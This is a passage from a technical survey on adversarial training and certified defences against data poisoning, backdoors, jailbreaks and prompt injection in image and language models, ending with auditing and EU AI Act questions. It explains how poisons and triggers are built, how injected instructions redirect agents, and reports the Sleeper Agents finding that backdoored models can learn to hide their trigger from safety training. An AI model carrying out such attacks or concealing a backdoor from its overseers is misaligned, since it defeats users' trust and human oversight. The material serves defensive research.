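Adversarial training works well against availability poisons that make small changes to correctly labelled images. It can also stop some targeted poisons, and one version was designed to do so. Its effect on backdoors depends on the trigger, and it sometimes makes the backdoor stronger. It produces a single network, which needs much less compute to run than the voting schemes for poisoned data but has no certificate.

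### Why a defence against evasion could help

Suppose a pixel in a clean training image has the value 100 and an attacker changes it to 106. The developer sees only the poisoned image. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 searches for the worst value between 98 and 114, which includes the original 100. A network that is correct for every value in this range is also correct on the clean image.

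Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, turned this idea into a theorem about delusive attacks, which are availability attacks that slightly change training inputs but leave the labels correct. If the attacker moves no input by more than ε, then for any classifier

average loss on clean data ≤ average worst-case loss within ε of the poisoned data

Adversarial training on the poisoned data tries to minimise the right-hand side. Ordinary training minimises only the loss at the poisoned inputs themselves, which does not limit the loss on clean data.

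The theorem is useful only under certain conditions:

- The attacker leaves the labels correct.
- The poison lies within the training budget, measured in the same norm.
- The network achieves a low worst-case loss on the poisoned data. If this loss stays high, the clean loss could be high too.
- The low loss carries over from the training examples to new ones.

Tao and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, while many weak features average 0.01 and −0.01. Every feature contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier gets 92% of clean examples right.

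An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can reverse the sign of every weak feature's average. The best classifier for the poisoned data then uses the weak features with the wrong sign, and its accuracy on clean data is 50%. Adversarial training with the same budget favours a classifier that ignores the weak features, because a change of 0.02 can reverse them. This classifier uses only the strong feature and is 84% accurate. It doesn't reach 92% because it doesn't use the weak features, which were useful before the attack.

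### Availability poisons

Tao and colleagues tested six poisons on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy after training on unaltered data and on three of the poisoned versions:

| Training data | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Each image altered to resemble another class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
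| One random pattern added to all images of a class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |
| L2C, an earlier attack | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |

The attacker created the random patterns in only 0.1 minutes. They are almost invisible, but the ordinary network seems to rely on them alone, and its accuracy on clean images is no better than chance. PGD training reached 82.8% to 86.7% accuracy on all six poisons, close to its 85.2% on clean data.

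In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered training images by attacking a network they had trained on clean data. An altered dog picture might contain features that the network associates with cats, but it keeps the label "dog". A new network trained on such pictures learns to associate these features with "dog" and classifies clean cat pictures as dogs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.6% to 6.3%.

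They tested several defences against a version of this poison that moves each class towards one other class. Adversarial training reached 83.0%. Differentially private training, which limits how much each example can change the weights and adds noise to every update, reached 24.6%. Random noise on the images gave 6.6%.

Fowl and colleagues conclude that none of the defences effectively recovers the accuracy of ordinary training on clean data. Tao and colleagues compare their results with adversarial training on clean data, so the two findings are compatible. Most of the remaining gap comes from the accuracy usually lost in adversarial training, rather than from the poison. To show how large this loss can be, Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 trained on clean data, whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training. The more recent ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison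 lost far less.

The defence is also hard to justify for a developer concerned only about clean accuracy, because ordinary training usually does better unless nearly all of the data is poisoned. When Fowl and colleagues poisoned 90% of the training images, ordinary training still reached 85.3% accuracy. When they poisoned half, it reached 92.2%.

### Choosing the training budget

The theorem requires the training budget to be at least as large as the poison's, but smaller budgets often work better in practice. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* tested this on several poisons with a budget of 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two of them, including RobustEM, which was built to resist adversarial training. The networks were trained with ten-step PGD and without the usual image cropping and flipping, so all the figures are lower than in the other tests.

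| Training budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising poison | 10.1% | 10.1% | 69.9% | 76.5% | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| RobustEM | 25.3% | 28.5% | 46.0% | 76.7% | 72.2% | 53.3% |

For both poisons, 6/255 was the best of these budgets. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) also reports similar accuracy with the fast gradient sign method, so the training attack needn't be strong. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) reports that poisons likewise lose their effect gradually as the l2 training budget grows.

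*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) points out that the developer doesn't know the attacker's budget but can adjust training to reduce the visible loss of accuracy. The adjustment requires some clean test data.

The type of change allowed in adversarial training matters as well as its size. Tao and colleagues trained networks on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. Either part was enough to identify the class, and networks trained without adversarial training used only the digit. An earlier attempt at adversarial training allowed changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, and the networks still did not use the photographs. Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph. When they replaced the digits with random ones, accuracy was about 90%, compared with about 50% in the earlier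 attempt.

### Poisons designed for adversarial training

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) challenges the view that a large enough training budget makes these poisons almost harmless. Its attack creates "entangled features", which make the images less useful for training with or without the defence. When the poisoning and training budgets were both 8/255, the attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 13.31%, about seven times as much as earlier attacks and as much as discarding 83% of the training data would have.

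The theorem of Tao and colleagues still holds here, but if an attacker moves images of cats and dogs so close together that their training ranges overlap, no network can classify every point in both ranges correctly. The worst-case loss then stays high, so the theorem guarantees little about clean accuracy.

The theorem also covers only clean accuracy. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes a poison that also attacks robustness. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 85% to 56% and their accuracy under attack from 51% to 0.6%. Wen and colleagues report that earlier poisons did little damage at equal budgets, so this poison's budget probably exceeded the training budget. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) includes a clear case of such a mismatch, with a poison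 budget of 16/255 and a training budget of 2/255, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

### Training against simulated targeted poisons

The theorem offers no protection against targeted poisons, even within the budget, because an error on one image barely affects the average loss. Geiping and colleagues changed the inner loop of adversarial training to deal with this. Instead of altering each image to raise the loss on that same image, their version alters some images so that training on them would change the network's answers on others:

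1. The code randomly splits each batch into "poison" images and "target" images. In most experiments, each image has a 75% chance of becoming a poison.
2. It chooses a false label for the targets, usually the most common label among the poison images.
3. It runs a known poisoning attack on the poison images. In gradient matching, the attack alters them until their loss gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would teach the network the false label.
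4. It updates the weights using the altered poison images and the unaltered targets, all with their original labels.

The simulated attack takes only 5 steps, compared with 250 for the real one, but it has the advantage of working on the network's current weights.

Geiping and colleagues compared this method with other defences on CIFAR-10 against Bullseye Polytope, an improved version of the dog-and-fish attack. The attacker altered 1% of the training images by up to 16/255, and the developer retrained only the last layer on the poisoned data. The attack's success rate is the share of 20 trials in which the model gave the target image the attacker's label.

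| Training method | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 92.0% | 8 |
| Differentially private, little noise | 100% | 92.7% | 8 |
| Differentially private, most noise | 85% | 69.8% | 8 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 |
| Adversarial, budget 16/255 | 5% | 59.0% | 43 |
| Simulated poisons, 50% of images | 70% | 89.8% | 35 |
| Simulated poisons, 75% of images | 10% | 88.6% | 40 |

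Attack success rates of 5% and 10% are only one and two successes in 20 trials, so ordinary adversarial training and the new method were about equally effective. The main benefit of simulating poisons is higher clean accuracy. Two filters that remove suspicious images did better, with no successful attacks and clean accuracies of 91.3% and 92.1%. However, Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images, which a developer wouldn't know, and note that this setting favours filters.

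For networks trained from scratch, training on simulated poisons cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0%. That result comes from only 20 trials, so the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training took 16 times as long.

The attackers in these tests knew about the defence. The best strategy that Geiping and colleagues found for them was to prepare the poison on a network trained with the same defence. An attacker might still find a better strategy, as has happened with many empirical defences against evasion.

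### Why adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to backdoors. They added a small patch to 5% of the training images and kept the correct labels. All of these images came from the class that the attacker wanted the patch to make the network predict. For CIFAR-10, this meant altering half of the images in that class.

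| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

An ordinary network can classify the patched training images by subtle features without learning the patch. Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that small changes can destroy. The patch is a strong signal that survives such changes and always appears with the same label, so the adversarially trained network learns it.

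Weng and colleagues present this as a general trade-off between robustness to evasion and robustness to backdoors. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper (2020) favours a narrower claim, that robust models are more likely to pick up triggers consistent with the image's class. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because other triggers give different results.

The trade-off also benefits defenders. Weng and colleagues tested a repair method that reconstructs the likely trigger after training and retrains the network to ignore it. It cut the patch trigger's success rate on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from 99.9% to 0%.

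### Trigger types and budgets

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the trigger and the training attack. Besides PGD, they used spatial adversarial training, in which the attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
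|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, correct labels | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Small patch, correct labels | l-infinity, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Small patch, correct labels | l-infinity, 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Small patch, correct labels | Spatial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Faint picture over the whole image, false labels | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Faint picture over the whole image, false labels | l-infinity, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

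For patches, attack success rose with the training budget up to 12/255, as Weng and colleagues had found, but fell at larger budgets. Gao and colleagues therefore call the earlier findings incomplete. Spatial training stopped the patch with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy, probably because moving pixels distorts the patch, but it didn't work well against the faint picture. Gao and colleagues conclude in the journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* that the common forms of adversarial training work only against certain trigger patterns.

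Noise augmentation was much less effective than adversarial training at a similar clean accuracy. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 gave a clean accuracy of 86.9%, but the attack using the faint picture still succeeded 56.9% of the time.

Since developers don't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined l-infinity and spatial adversarial training. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. Differentially private training did worse on both measures, with 75.5% attack success and 70.7% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the combined method lowered clean accuracy by almost 20 points.

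Geiping and colleagues also tried to simulate patch backdoors during training. Searching for the worst patch took about six hours and hardly helped. Pasting random pieces of other training images into each image, a standard technique called CutMix, took no extra time. It reduced the success rate of a patch showing the Firefox logo from 79.7% to 25.6%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But a defence that works against one type of poison may be useless against another. CutMix left the network at 10.1% accuracy against the availability poison of Fowl and colleagues.

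### Which conflicts the threat models explain

Differences in the labels may explain part of the conflict over backdoors. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports a backdoor that always succeeded after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after PGD training. In the most heavily poisoned test, the adversarially trained network misclassified 33% of its training examples but only 6% of test examples. This suggests that the poisoned examples had false labels and that the network didn't learn them. Weng and colleagues used correct labels, so their network could learn the trigger without contradicting the rest of the image. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The comparison by Gao and colleagues can't separate the effects of labels and trigger shape, because their patches had correct labels and their faint pictures had false ones.

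*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that adversarial training made three CIFAR-10 networks much more robust to PGD attacks but did not reduce the success of a newer backdoor called Grond. This result is harder to explain, because Grond's trigger is a special type of adversarial perturbation, which adversarial training might be expected to resist. Robustness to evasion is therefore poor evidence that a network has no backdoor, even when the trigger resembles an evasion attack.

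### Why there is no certificate

None of these forms of adversarial training certifies a model against poisoning. Developers can't turn the theorem of Tao and colleagues into a guarantee for a particular large network, because PGD may miss the worst change. The theorem also limits only the average error, not the error on a particular test image. And without the clean originals, nobody can check that the poison stayed within the budget. Tao and colleagues suggest replacing PGD with certified training methods, and note that their defence still lacks an analysis of how well robustness carries over to new data.

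A training log doesn't show whether adversarial training protected a model from poisoned data either. The same record of PGD training at 8/255 could come from a network that recovered from an availability poison or from one whose backdoor was strengthened by the training.

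## Do the two defences work for language models?

Adversarial training has recently made some language models much harder to manipulate, though no proof backs these results. Randomized smoothing also blocks many attacks on text, but its guarantees depend on assumptions that attackers can break. For poisoned data, certificates exist only for the later stages of training, and running a model with them takes a lot of compute.

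A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Research on evasion concentrates on two attacks. In a jailbreak, the user words a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads for an honest user.

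### What changes with text

Tokens are discrete, so a token can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Gaussian noise therefore has no direct equivalent for tokens, and the l2 theorem doesn't apply to them.

A "small change" is also hard to define for text. Researchers can count changed characters or tokens, but the count has little to do with meaning. Deleting "not" changes one token and reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every token and keep the meaning. A defence designed for changes of a few tokens does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

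The outputs are also open-ended. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026, *LocalAlign*). Noisy copies of a prompt will rarely produce identical answers, so smoothing methods usually sort the answers into two categories, such as refusing and complying, and count the votes for each.

Sorting the answers requires a judge, which can make mistakes. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked 1,024 answers by hand and found that a standard test, which looks for a telltale word, had wrongly reported 67 successful attacks. For example, the test could find "cat" inside "indicate". They therefore count an attack as successful only if nine verdicts from three language models all agree.

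### SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues introduced SmoothLLM in 2023 as a defence against jailbreaks. According to Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, it was the first with a formal certificate. It works in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Use a classifier to decide whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
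4. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers that agree with it.

The certificate covers attacks that append a suffix to a harmful request. It assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once k or more of its characters change. Under that assumption, the guarantee depends on how often at least k of the random changes fall in the suffix. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. At least six changes fall in the suffix in 97.8% of copies, so if k is 6, the attack fails on nearly every copy and loses the vote.

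The calculation is sound, but unlike the theorem for images, it depends on an assumption about the attack and the language model.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two models with 7 billion parameters each, and found that attack success declines gradually. For scattered changes on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

attack success after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

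After six changes, about 4.4% of attacks still succeed. The fitted curve never falls below 1.3%, or 4.3% when the changes affect one consecutive block of characters.

They assume instead that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, each copy in the example defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. A vote over ten copies then stops the attack more than 99.99% of the time.

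That last figure is too optimistic if attacks differ in strength. The formula is valid only if ε holds for each attack, but the fitted curve describes average success. Suppose one attack in twenty survives almost every change and the others always fail. The average is still 5%, but the strong attack succeeds on most copies, and so in the majority vote, however many copies the system makes. The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and a suffix designed to survive character changes could have a very different curve.

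### Guarantees claimed in 2026

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step, such as spell-checking or paraphrasing, after the random changes. This is the text version of putting a denoiser in front of an image classifier. They prove that the vote refuses a harmful request with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to a refusal with probability

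α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N )

For ε = 0.05, α must be at least 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with 100. The theorem shows how voting amplifies a majority, but not that α is high enough for any particular attack. The argument that stronger disruption raises α assumes that α grows at least in proportion to the disruption. An operator could estimate α for one prompt by sampling, but the estimate would give no information about similar prompts, whereas an image certificate covers every image within its radius.

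In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim a guarantee of that stronger type. Their system makes copies of the user's prompt, hides a random selection of tokens in each, and decides whether to refuse by a vote across the copies. Before deployment, they fine-tune the model on prompts with hidden tokens, much as noise augmentation prepares an image classifier. They report that the success rate of one type of optimised attack on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

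The claimed certificate is the number of tokens an attacker can replace without changing the decision. Let P₀ be the probability that a copy shows none of the replaced tokens. Cheng and colleagues certify the decision if the winner's lead exceeds 1 − 2P₀. But the attacker can influence a share 1 − P₀ of the copies, and each switched vote reduces the lead by two votes, so by the usual argument the lead must exceed 2(1 − P₀).

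Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy shows 50 of them, and "refuse" wins by 60% to 40%. One replaced token appears in half of the copies, so P₀ = 0.5. The printed condition then requires only a lead above zero, so it certifies the refusal. In the worst case, that token could switch the vote of every copy that contains it, leaving "refuse" with 10%. The condition is therefore too weak unless another property of the model rules this out. The low attack success rate is still evidence that the defence works against the attacks tested.

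### Searching for attacks during adversarial training

The min-max objective requires a strong attack on the current weights at every training step. The code can find one for images by following the gradient. In text, following the gradient usually leads to a point that matches no token, so the code has to try many replacements and run the model on each.

Gong and colleagues estimate the computation needed to train a defence against prompt injection. Ordinary fine-tuning took about 2.5 hours on two H100 graphics processors, or about 5 GPU-hours, and adding a token search would take about 31,928 GPU-hours. They describe the increase as more than four orders of magnitude, which is correct only if one compares 31,928 GPU-hours with 2.5 hours. In GPU-hours, the increase is about 6,400-fold, which is still prohibitive.

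LocalAlign avoids the search by training on wrong answers that are harder to reject. Suppose the user asks whether a forecast is sunny, and the correct answer is "True". Earlier training data might contain an injected instruction to multiply some numbers, with the answer "98". LocalAlign instead uses a language model to write an injected instruction with a closer wrong answer, such as "False", and trains the model to prefer "True". It gives more weight to examples whose wrong answer is closer to the correct one.

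On questions about scientific papers, adaptive attacks that used no token optimisation succeeded 9% of the time against LocalAlign, compared with 56% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on fixed injection templates. The evidence for the idea behind LocalAlign is weaker. Closer wrong answers were more likely under the defended model, but the correlation was only −0.22, so closeness explains about 5% of the variation in likelihood.

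SecPO does search for attacks, but it works with whole instructions instead of single tokens. For each training example, the code does the following:

1. An attacker model proposes eight versions of the injected instruction.
2. The current checkpoint answers each version.
3. A judge model scores how far each answer follows the injection, and the best version becomes the starting point for the next round.
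4. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the code trains the model on the strongest version.

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way in 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 288 GPU-hours. That is less than 1% of the estimate for token search, but the two figures come from different set-ups, and the 288 GPU-hours exclude the attacker and judge models, which ran on Google's servers.

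SecPO also changes the loss. Let y₊ be the answer to the user's instruction and y₋ the answer to the injected one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the undefended model. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where

m = β · [ log( π(y₊ | injected) / π(y₋ | injected) ) − log( π₀(y₊ | clean) / π₀(y₋ | clean) ) ]

Here "injected" and "clean" are the input with and without the attacker's instruction, and β is 0.1. Meta-SecAlign uses the same formula but also runs π₀ on the injected input, where the undefended model often gives the attacker's answer the higher probability.

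Suppose the second logarithm is −5 on the injected input and +5 on the clean one, and the model being trained is equally likely to give either answer. Meta-SecAlign's m is then 0.5 and its loss is 0.47, because the model already does better than the undefended one. SecPO's m is −0.5 and its loss is 0.97, so training pushes the model harder towards the correct answer.

### Results under adaptive testing

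Chen and colleagues tested the models with three adaptive attacks that they had not used in training. The table gives the average success rates, with up to 800 attempts per example for two of the attacks and ten for the third.

| Model | Fixed templates, old loss (Meta-SecAlign) | Searched attacks, old loss | Searched attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 89.6% | 28.2% | 10.5% |
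| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 92.6% | 38.0% | 9.2% |

A set of fixed attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama and 1.4% of the time against the SecPO version. These attacks were too weak to reveal most of the difference in security between the two, a problem that also occurs when testing image classifiers.

SecPO barely changed ordinary performance. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen. A model trained to ignore instructions in documents probably loses much less ordinary performance than an adversarially trained image classifier, because legitimate documents rarely contain instructions that the model needs to follow.

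To train Qwen, Chen and colleagues reused the attacks they had found against Llama instead of searching for new ones, which reduced the compute to 56 GPU-hours. The log of such a run would show ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, so an auditor would need the dataset's history to see that it contained attacks found by search.

The results also carried over to agents, which are language models that use tools such as email. On 80 agent tasks, with up to 800 attempts each, attack success fell from 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign to 8.8% with SecPO. The 8.8% comes from only seven tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 17%.

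Two of the three adaptive attacks use the same general approach as the search in training, so a very different attack might do better. The method also requires the system to mark which text is untrusted, and it doesn't address harmful requests from users. The injected text in the attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task.

### Embeddings and internal activations

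Training can also avoid token search by attacking the model's internal numbers. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and each layer computes new lists, called activations. These values are continuous, so training code can alter them with PGD, just as it alters pixels. Embedding-space adversarial training changes the embeddings, and latent adversarial training changes the activations in later layers.

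Embedding attacks are fast, but the altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so the model may learn to resist changes that no attacker can make. Replacing one real word with another can also move an embedding further than the limit set in training. Other researchers have used embedding attacks in training against jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues tried them for prompt injection and found them faster than token search but not effective.

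Activation consistency training also works on activations but doesn't search for harmful changes to them. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) run a clean prompt through the original model and an altered version of the prompt through the model being trained. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, measured in every layer at the last few tokens before the answer, which are the same in both prompts.

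They compared activation training with output training, which trains the model to reproduce its clean answer, on five models that write out their reasoning. On one set of fixed prompt injections, output training did better for GPT-OSS-20B, with 4.4% attack success compared with 29.6%. Under an adaptive attacker trained against each defended model, activation training did better, with 37.0% compared with 57.4%. Neither method defended Gemma-4-E4B well. Against adaptive jailbreaks, activation training brought attack success close to zero on three of the five models.

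### Defence compute and model size

Adversarial training would become less practical for larger models if they needed a larger share of their training compute for defence. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested whether they do, using public data from Howe and colleagues, who had adversarially trained Pythia language models as text classifiers. Canale registered the analysis before looking at the outcomes.

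The eight classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For the main task, spam detection, Canale measured the compute needed to reduce attack success to 10% without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. This defence compute grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute grew in proportion to N because every model had trained on the same amount of text. Defence compute therefore fell as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

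However, the training recipe varied with size, from up to 60 rounds of adversarial training for the smallest model to five for the largest, which probably makes the exponent too low. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the interval for the exponent runs from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to support a conclusion. The attack was also the same for every size, although Howe and colleagues had found that extra compute helps attackers more than it helps adversarial training. When training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target. The result is encouraging for small classifiers but weak evidence about today's much larger chat models.

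### Poisoned text and certificates

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoor triggers based on sentence structure and poisons that apply to a whole topic, such as politics. Such triggers are harder to find by searching the training data than a fixed string is.

Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about the same number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes. If a developer collects ten times as much text, the attacker needs to poison only about a tenth of the previous share. A poisoning budget for language models should therefore state a number of documents as well as a percentage.

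Certificates based on partitions already count examples. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend them from single labels to generated text. The models, each fine-tuned on one part of the data, vote on every token. This provides two guarantees:

- **Stability** means that no attack within the budget can change the text at all.
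- **Validity** means that no attack within the budget can produce a particular harmful output.

Suppose 20 models cast 13 votes for one token, six for a second and one for a third. An attacker who controls four models can make the second token win, but needs seven to make the third win outright. If the third token is the harmful one, the validity guarantee is stronger than the stability guarantee. A guarantee for longer text is only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest token, because changing one token can alter everything after it.

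Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on a model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to cause a different valid tool call. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. Running all 500 in sequence on one processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

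Guarantees for conversation are much weaker. With 20 models trained on human preference data, a single poisoned example could not change about the first six tokens of an answer, on average. With nine poisoned examples, that average fell below one token. The validity guarantee still covered eight or nine tokens, but it rules out only one exact wording of a harmful answer, so a paraphrase would need its own certificate.

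Voting also helped against more poison than any certificate covers. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the highest attack success rate they measured fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the vote. The certificates also don't cover a backdoor that was already in the pretrained network.

### Sleeper Agents

Adversarial training can also make a text backdoor harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with safety training. The backdoors survived best in the largest models, and adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

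Adversarial training can hide a backdoor when the training attack finds prompts that resemble the trigger but don't contain it. The model learns to behave well on those prompts, but its response to the real trigger doesn't change. Later tests then show fewer failures even though the backdoor remains. Weng and colleagues had earlier found a related problem with patch triggers in image classifiers.

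Canale later planted a similar backdoor in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the defender knew the trigger and included it in half of the training prompts, 128 to 256 examples were enough to suppress the backdoor. When the defender didn't know the trigger and trained only on harmless prompts, the backdoor survived in four of the five models. That training didn't include a search for attacks, so it doesn't test whether better adversarial training would have found the trigger. Canale also froze the weights that held the backdoor, so safety training could counteract the backdoor but not erase it. This may have made it more persistent than a backdoor in an ordinary model.

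## What can an auditor confirm from the training code and logs?

An auditor with the training code and logs can usually tell whether the code implements the defence correctly and whether the logs are consistent with the claim that it ran. The auditor can't tell from the code and logs alone whether the logged run produced the released model, or whether the defence worked.

### Four claims in one

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements for which people can offer evidence and arguments. "We applied the defence" combines four such claims, and each needs different evidence:

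| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code contains the step | The source code, and tests of it on a small batch | The developer may have switched the step off |
| The code ran with the step switched on | The settings of that run, its logs and its compute records | The released weights may come from another run |
| That run produced these weights | A link between the run and the checkpoints, for example from replay | The step may have failed, as in catastrophic overfitting |
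| The step had its intended effect | Attacks on the finished model, or certificates for it | A stronger attack may succeed where no certificate applies |

The last row is a property claim and the others are process claims. A property claim can be true even when the process claims are false. For example, a developer could download a robust model from RobustBench and falsely state that its own code had trained it.

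### What the EU AI Act lets an assessor see

An outside auditor's access to the training code and logs depends on the law or on an agreement with the developer. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in biometrics or hiring, to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Paragraph 5 calls for measures against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples "where appropriate".

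The article does not mention adversarial training or randomized smoothing, and it sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. A developer could comply by other means, so an assessor would normally check a defence that the developer chose. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the technical standards that will specify the details.

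*Annex IV* lists what the developer's technical documentation must contain. Several items are relevant here:

- the steps taken to develop the system, and the training techniques
- any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements
- the computing resources used for training
- the cybersecurity measures
- test logs that the responsible people have dated and signed

The list doesn't include the training code, the logs of the training run or the checkpoints.

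Many high-risk systems will have no outside assessor. Under Article 43 as adopted in 2024, developers assess their own compliance in seven of the eight areas of use listed in Annex III to the Act. In the remaining area, biometrics, a developer needs a notified body (an officially recognised independent assessor) unless it has fully applied the relevant standards or common specifications. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment procedure for that product. The 2026 amendments changed parts of Article 43.

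*Annex VII* gives a notified body access in stages. The body examines the documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand further evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the developer's are unsatisfactory. The annex doesn't mention source code, and it lets the body inspect the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

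Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules for systems on the market, can obtain source code under *Article 74*. They must make a reasoned request and show that they need the code to assess compliance. They must also have exhausted the checks based on the developer's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, amended the Act to move the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

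Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, high-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Act does not routinely give an auditor the code, logs and checkpoints from the start, so the auditor would probably need a contract or a voluntary agreement to get them.

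### Reading an adversarial-training step

This pseudocode performs PGD training on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The function `scale` normalises each pixel value by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, assumed here to be 0.25.

```
 1  for x, y in training_batches:
 2      x_train = x
 3      if config.adv_train:
 4          x_adv = clip(x + uniform(-eps, eps), 0, 1)
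 5          repeat K times:
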